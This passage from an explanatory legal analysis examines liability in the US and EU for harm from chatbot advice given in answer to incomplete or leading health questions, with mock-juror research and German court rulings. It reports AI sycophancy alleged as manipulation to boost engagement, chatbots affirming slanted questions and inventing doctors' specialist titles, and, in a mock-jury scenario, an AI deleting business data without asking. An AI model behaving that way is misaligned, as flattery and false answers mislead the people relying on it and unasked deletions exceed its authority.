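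Facts about the man can help his case. He knew that the stairs brought on the tightness, so he would probably have answered the question correctly, and his family might testify that he goes to the doctor when someone tells him to. If the log shows that he ignored similar advice the week before, the developer will use that against him.

### Reducing the award for the user's own fault

Even if the man wins on all of this, the jury may find him partly at fault. Section 17 of the Restatement allows a court to reduce an award when the plaintiff's own lack of reasonable care helped cause the harm. States differ in how they do this, as this example with a $100,000 loss shows.

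| User's share of the fault | Award reduced in proportion | No award at 50% or more | No award for any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

California reduces awards in proportion to the plaintiff's share of the fault. Florida did the same until 2023 and now generally gives nothing to a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault. Maryland is one of the few places where any fault by the plaintiff still defeats a negligence claim.

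The omission should reduce the man's damages little, if at all. Fault here means falling short of reasonable care, and most people in his place would also have left out the stairs. According to the comments to section 17, a buyer generally has no reason to expect a defect in a new product, and so has little reason to look for one. Florida's Supreme Court went further in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), holding that failing to discover a defect or guard against it is no defence to strict liability, though other carelessness can be. A developer that blames the man for not realising the chatbot had missed something is making nearly the same argument the court rejected.

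His conduct afterwards is a stronger basis for finding him at fault. If the pain got worse overnight and he kept doing his breathing exercises, a jury could reasonably assign him a share of the fault. The hospital doctor who left out a kidney test would get a larger share, but the injured person in that case is the patient, and the doctor's carelessness shouldn't reduce the patient's award.

### Disputes still open in December 2026

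The lawsuit closest to the man's case is a Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI in a California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he therefore delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). These are allegations, and to decide the case a court would need to know what he told the chatbot, what it answered and asked, and whether a reasonable person with his symptoms would have waited. If he mentioned everything important and the chatbot still reassured him, his case would be stronger than the man's but less relevant to underspecified prompts.

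Most of the other lawsuits concern mental health. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and reinforced delusions, among other harms, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December. Several allegations there are that the chatbot agreed too readily, so a ruling on whether sycophancy can be a design defect would also matter to people who ask leading questions about their health.

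State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite dangerous medical advice as one example of harm, and sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

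That charge depends largely on what OpenAI told the public. A state could win by showing that the company promised more safety than it delivered, and would not need to identify a reasonable alternative design. The man would still have to prove a defect in his own case, though the states' suits might help him if they bring out internal documents about what the company knew.

### How 199 mock jurors divided the blame

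Nguyen and colleagues had no verdicts to study, so they ran an experiment in November 2026 with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each juror read two of four invented cases in which AI played a part in an accidental loss of $100,000, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

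Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI itself in at least one case. They did so more often when the company had contributed to the harm. Some treated the AI as having a will of its own. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting business data without asking and assigned no separate blame to its maker.

In court, that blame has to go somewhere. There is a good case for giving it all to the company, either because employers answer for their employees' wrongs or because makers answer for their products. Nguyen and colleagues use that as one benchmark. They call any departure from it "blame leakage", measured by how much the victim's and the user's shares rise in total:

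absolute leakage = rise in victim's share + rise in user's share

This measure is demanding. A juror who simply scales up the remaining shares to reach 100% also counts as leaking blame, although American courts often divide a bankrupt defendant's share in just that way. A second measure therefore compares each new share with the scaled-up old one:

proportional benchmark = 100 × old share / (100 − AI's share)

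In one case, three participants started from the same division of responsibility: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI.

| New division | Victim | Company | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | none |
| Participant 99 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | none |
| Participant 33 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

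Participant 33 gave the company less blame when the AI was not involved. Under a rule that reduces awards in proportion, this would have cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the usable answers. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The proportional figure is better evidence that people shift blame onto humans because it leaves out those who only rescaled. This pattern resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Even 27% may be too high, because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, and some participants could have changed their minds.

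One of the cases contains an underspecified health prompt. A man who wants to lose weight asks a friend for a plan, and the friend, who doesn't know the man has kidney disease, asks an AI. The AI suggests a safe diet and says that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The friend adds a weekly fast. The man reads the warning, tells nobody about his kidneys, follows both the diet and the fast, and ends up in hospital. When the AI was removed from the list of parties who could be at fault, participants assigned the man 64.3% of the fault on average, more than the roughly 50% the researchers had intended. With that share, he would recover nothing in many states.

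This result is less discouraging for the man with the tight chest than it looks, because the dieter knew about his condition and had read a warning that named it. Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When one party met more of these conditions than another, participants assigned it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the same shares of fault were shuffled at random. The man could have mentioned the stairs, but his lawyer can argue that he had no reason to think he should.

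These averages may not apply to real trials. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they answered without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Hans, who found that jurors hold companies to a higher standard than individuals but are suspicious of injured people who sue. It isn't obvious which attitude would have more influence in a chatbot case.

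### Making one defendant pay for everyone

Shifting blame to a user with no money can leave a victim unpaid. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 1% of the fault to the victim, 1% to the company and 98% to a user who can't pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim collects $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount the two defendants owe from either one, so the company pays $99,000. The company can usually seek the user's $98,000 share from the user, but it bears that loss if the user has no money.

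Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislators adopt joint and several liability for accidents in which two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a harm that can't be split between them. Nevada and Oregon provide precedents, as both normally make careless defendants liable only for their own shares of the harm but make exceptions for some environmental harm.

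One objection is that jurors who want the victim paid might find an innocent company 1% at fault. To test this, the researchers taught some participants a rule with a sharp threshold and showed them on a live calculator what their percentages meant in dollars. Few participants moved a finding across the threshold. Of 58 answers that assigned the company no fault before the participant learned about joint and several liability, two assigned it some afterwards. Across the four rules tested, participants moved a finding over the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without thresholds. One person lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

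That is somewhat reassuring, but the test was undemanding. The researchers never said who could afford to pay, so participants had no particular reason to fear that the victim would go uncompensated. Across all four rules combined, they also found a small shift towards outcomes that favour victims (3.9 percentage points, 95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The proposal would help the kidney patient. If her loss is $200,000, the clinic is 60% at fault and the developer 40%, and the clinic goes bankrupt, she would collect $80,000 from the developer under proportionate liability and the full $200,000 under joint and several liability. The proposal would also expose small deployers, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, and careless users. A friend who shared a bad diet plan and owns a house could have to pay a bankrupt start-up's share.

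Joint and several liability would change nothing for the man with the tight chest. He is both the user and the victim, so any fault that jurors shift from the AI to the user reduces his own award. Nguyen and colleagues note that the rule doesn't let a victim recover the share of damages assigned to his own fault. He would need the judge to explain to the jury that not knowing which facts matter isn't the same as being careless.

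## Applying European law

If the man with the tight chest lived in Munich, his own fault could still reduce his award, but he would find it easier to show that a chatbot is a product and to obtain the developer's evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026.

### When the new rules start

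A directive requires EU member states to pass matching national laws, in this case by 9 December 2026, so the man would sue under German law. If a government misses the deadline, people generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

The original text covered products marketed after 9 December, while the 1985 law continued to apply only to those marketed before that date, so neither covered a product marketed on 9 December itself. In May 2026, a correction to the start date closed this gap.

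Deciding when a chatbot was launched is harder. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but OpenAI keeps replacing the model behind it. The directive's articles don't address this directly, but they restart the ten-year limit on claims after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee and that alters or increases the danger. By analogy, replacing the model could make a chatbot a new product, while a routine update might not. If the man's chatbot counts as an old product, the 1985 law applies, and it doesn't mention software.

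### Software is a product, but information is not

The new directive lists software as a product, even when a company supplies it for free. It exempts open-source software only if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory text, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. American courts have not settled either point.

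The developer's one remaining argument is that the same recital excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction to an Austrian newspaper that had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the newspaper as a physical object.

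The developer will compare the chatbot's answer, "quite possibly", to the horseradish column. The man can reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated the answer and failed to ask about effort. His argument seems stronger because the directive explicitly mentions software, but no court has ruled on it.

### Foreseeable use and warnings

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. A claimant doesn't have to propose a safer design, though many American states require one. A developer can't lower the standard by arguing that everyone knows chatbots are unreliable, because the test is what people are *entitled* to expect.

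A worried patient's honest failure to mention the stairs is foreseeable use. The recitals extend foreseeable use even to some misuse, if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration, and the patient's omission is easier to excuse than that.

A court considers a product's labels and instructions, among other circumstances, so a warning can matter. But according to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A standing notice to check important information would therefore do little to help the developer. A sentence in the answer telling the man to see a doctor if effort brings on the tightness could help more, because the answer might then have been safe enough. The developer also can't exclude its liability to an injured person through its terms of use.

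The directive suits products that change after launch better than older rules do. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If another update like the flattering GPT-4o one injured someone, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the original version had no defect.

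A manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence might protect a developer from a claim over an odd effect of wording that no researcher had yet found. It is unlikely to work for sycophancy or missing facts, which researchers have studied for years.

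### Evidence and presumptions

To rerun the failed conversation properly, the man needs records that usually only the companies have. Under the directive, he must first present enough evidence to make his claim plausible, perhaps the chat log, his medical records and some reruns on the public chatbot. The developer must then disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If it refuses, the court presumes the product is defective. The developer can also ask for evidence, such as earlier chats in which the man ignored similar advice.

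He still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several other presumptions can help him:

- The court presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the man shows that what he alleges is likely.

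The developer may rebut any of these. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, one model gave an incomplete emergency number, which would probably count as an obvious malfunction. The answer "Quite possibly" would not, because it looks sensible.

The presumption about causation could make the biggest difference. Suppose again that a clarifying question would have prevented 40% of injuries like his. In the United States, he would probably lose on that figure alone. Under the directive, if he proves the defect and the court accepts that a heart attack is typical of it, the developer has to show that the defect did not cause his. The developer would point out that 60% of people in his position would have been hurt anyway, and a court might accept that. But often nobody will have a reliable figure, and then the uncertainty counts against the developer instead of the man.

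### Whose fault reduces the award

A court may reduce or refuse the man's compensation if his own fault contributed to the damage. The directive has no formula for this, so the outcome will depend largely on national law. As in the United States, his omission should count for less than ignoring worsening pain would.

A third party's fault does not reduce what the injured person can claim. Suppose a hospital doctor asks a defective model about a dose but leaves out the patient's kidney test. The model recommends too much, and the patient loses €100,000. Even if the doctor was 70% to blame, the patient can claim the full €100,000 from the developer. The developer can then try to recover a share from the hospital if national law allows it.

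The patient with the metformin question would also be better protected. A clinic that puts its own name on a chatbot probably counts as its manufacturer, even if a contractor built it. The developer is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the chatbot defective. It is not liable if the defect came from the clinic's design of the chatbot or its instructions to the developer. When both are liable, the patient can collect full compensation from either, even if the other goes bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues want American legislators to ensure the same result.

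### A leading question that costs only money

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It also covers financial losses that result from these, such as the man's lost wages, but not purely financial losses.

Suppose the tenant with the damp flat types, "My landlord has to pay for the repairs, so I'd win in court, right?" The chatbot agrees, the tenant sues and loses, and the case costs €3,000. The tenant has no claim under the directive, however bad the answer was. If dangerous advice from the chatbot about removing the mould had instead put the tenant in hospital, the directive could cover €3,000 in lost wages.

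The tenant can still use national law, but that may not help much. In Germany, someone who gives advice generally doesn't have to pay for losses from following it, unless a contract, a tort or another law makes them liable. A tenant who pays for the chatbot could argue that the subscription is such a contract.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for preventing harm and leaves compensation to other laws. As adopted in 2024, most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot that answers a question about chest tightness isn't automatically high-risk. The kidney clinic's chatbot could be, if it legally counts as such a medical device. A clinic that changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

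The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The provider should reduce risks in the same order as in ISO 14971, starting with design and ending with information for users. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people. This requirement could easily cover misleading prompts, although the Act doesn't mention them. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may be dangerous.

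The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it. It must also make sure that input data under its control is relevant to the system's purpose. If a hospital's system sends dosing questions to a high-risk model without the patient's kidney results, the hospital may breach that duty. The man at home has none of these duties because he isn't a deployer.

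The AI literacy duty is broader because it also covers systems that aren't high-risk. As adopted, the Act requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI for them, understand it well enough. This duty would require the clinic to train its nurses but not its patients.

Under the original timetable, the literacy duty applied from February 2025, most high-risk duties from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two sets of high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed dropping the companies' literacy duty and having governments and the Commission encourage training instead. The dates also affect court cases, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that a product is defective,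 but only if the rule already applied to the company.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

German courts have already decided cases about false AI answers under older national laws. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making a series of false or unfounded claims about two related publishing companies. In January, a search for the name of their online shop and "Betrugsmasche" (scam) had produced an AI Overview, the summary Google shows with its search results. It began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. The AI had confused the publishers with unrelated firms. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers.

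The search worked much like a leading prompt, since it paired a name with an accusation, which the overview then affirmed. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche", so the company that ran the model also helped word the search.

Google argued that it was only presenting other people's information. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. At the hearing, Google added that users know they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true but held that being able to disprove a statement by further research does not usually excuse whoever made it. It applied the same reasoning as German press law, under which a publisher can be liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it. It also observed that the feature would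 be much less useful if people had to check every link.

According to the judgment, the summary carried the label "AI Overview" and symbols that opened the sources, and clicking on a three-dot icon opened a box with further explanations. The overview itself contained no warning that it might be unreliable, which was one reason the court thought users had no cause to check it. A company that puts a clear warning on every answer could therefore try to distinguish its case, but it would still face the court's point that being able to check an answer doesn't excuse a false one.

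Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling's practical effect is limited. The court granted an interim injunction to companies that Google's overview had defamed, and it did not have to find Google careless to do so. It awarded no compensation, but Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. The overview also advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. A customer who followed that advice, refused to pay a genuine bill and incurred collection costs would need a different claim to recover them.

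The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and similar text still appeared on 10 February. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No outcome appears to have been reported. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case before it because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

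### A clinic's chatbot in Hamm

Sixteen days before the Munich ruling, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a case against a deployer. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. It had asked a beauty clinic's chatbot whether the clinic's directors, "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot replied that they were. Asked two further questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training.

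The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the website it drew its information from contained no such error. It added that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the false answers. The court held that the answers were nevertheless the clinic's own commercial conduct, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it said. After the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the system prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court concluded that the clinic could have done this before launch, since patients were bound to ask about its doctors' qualifications.

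The clinic also claimed that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check the answers. The court found no basis for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more because they believe machines make fewer errors. It cited no study for this view, but its other argument doesn't depend on one. It reasoned that a clinic would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to distrust it.

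As in Munich, the court ordered the company to stop but awarded nothing to misled customers. The company only had to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The court considered the association's questions neutral, so it expressly left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. The search in Munich contained an accusation, which Google's autocomplete had offered, but the companies described in the overview sued, not a user it had misled. Neither ruling therefore settles what happens when someone asks a leading question and is hurt by the answer. An appeal in the Hamm case may not settle it either, since the Federal Court of Justice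 could decide the case without considering leading questions.
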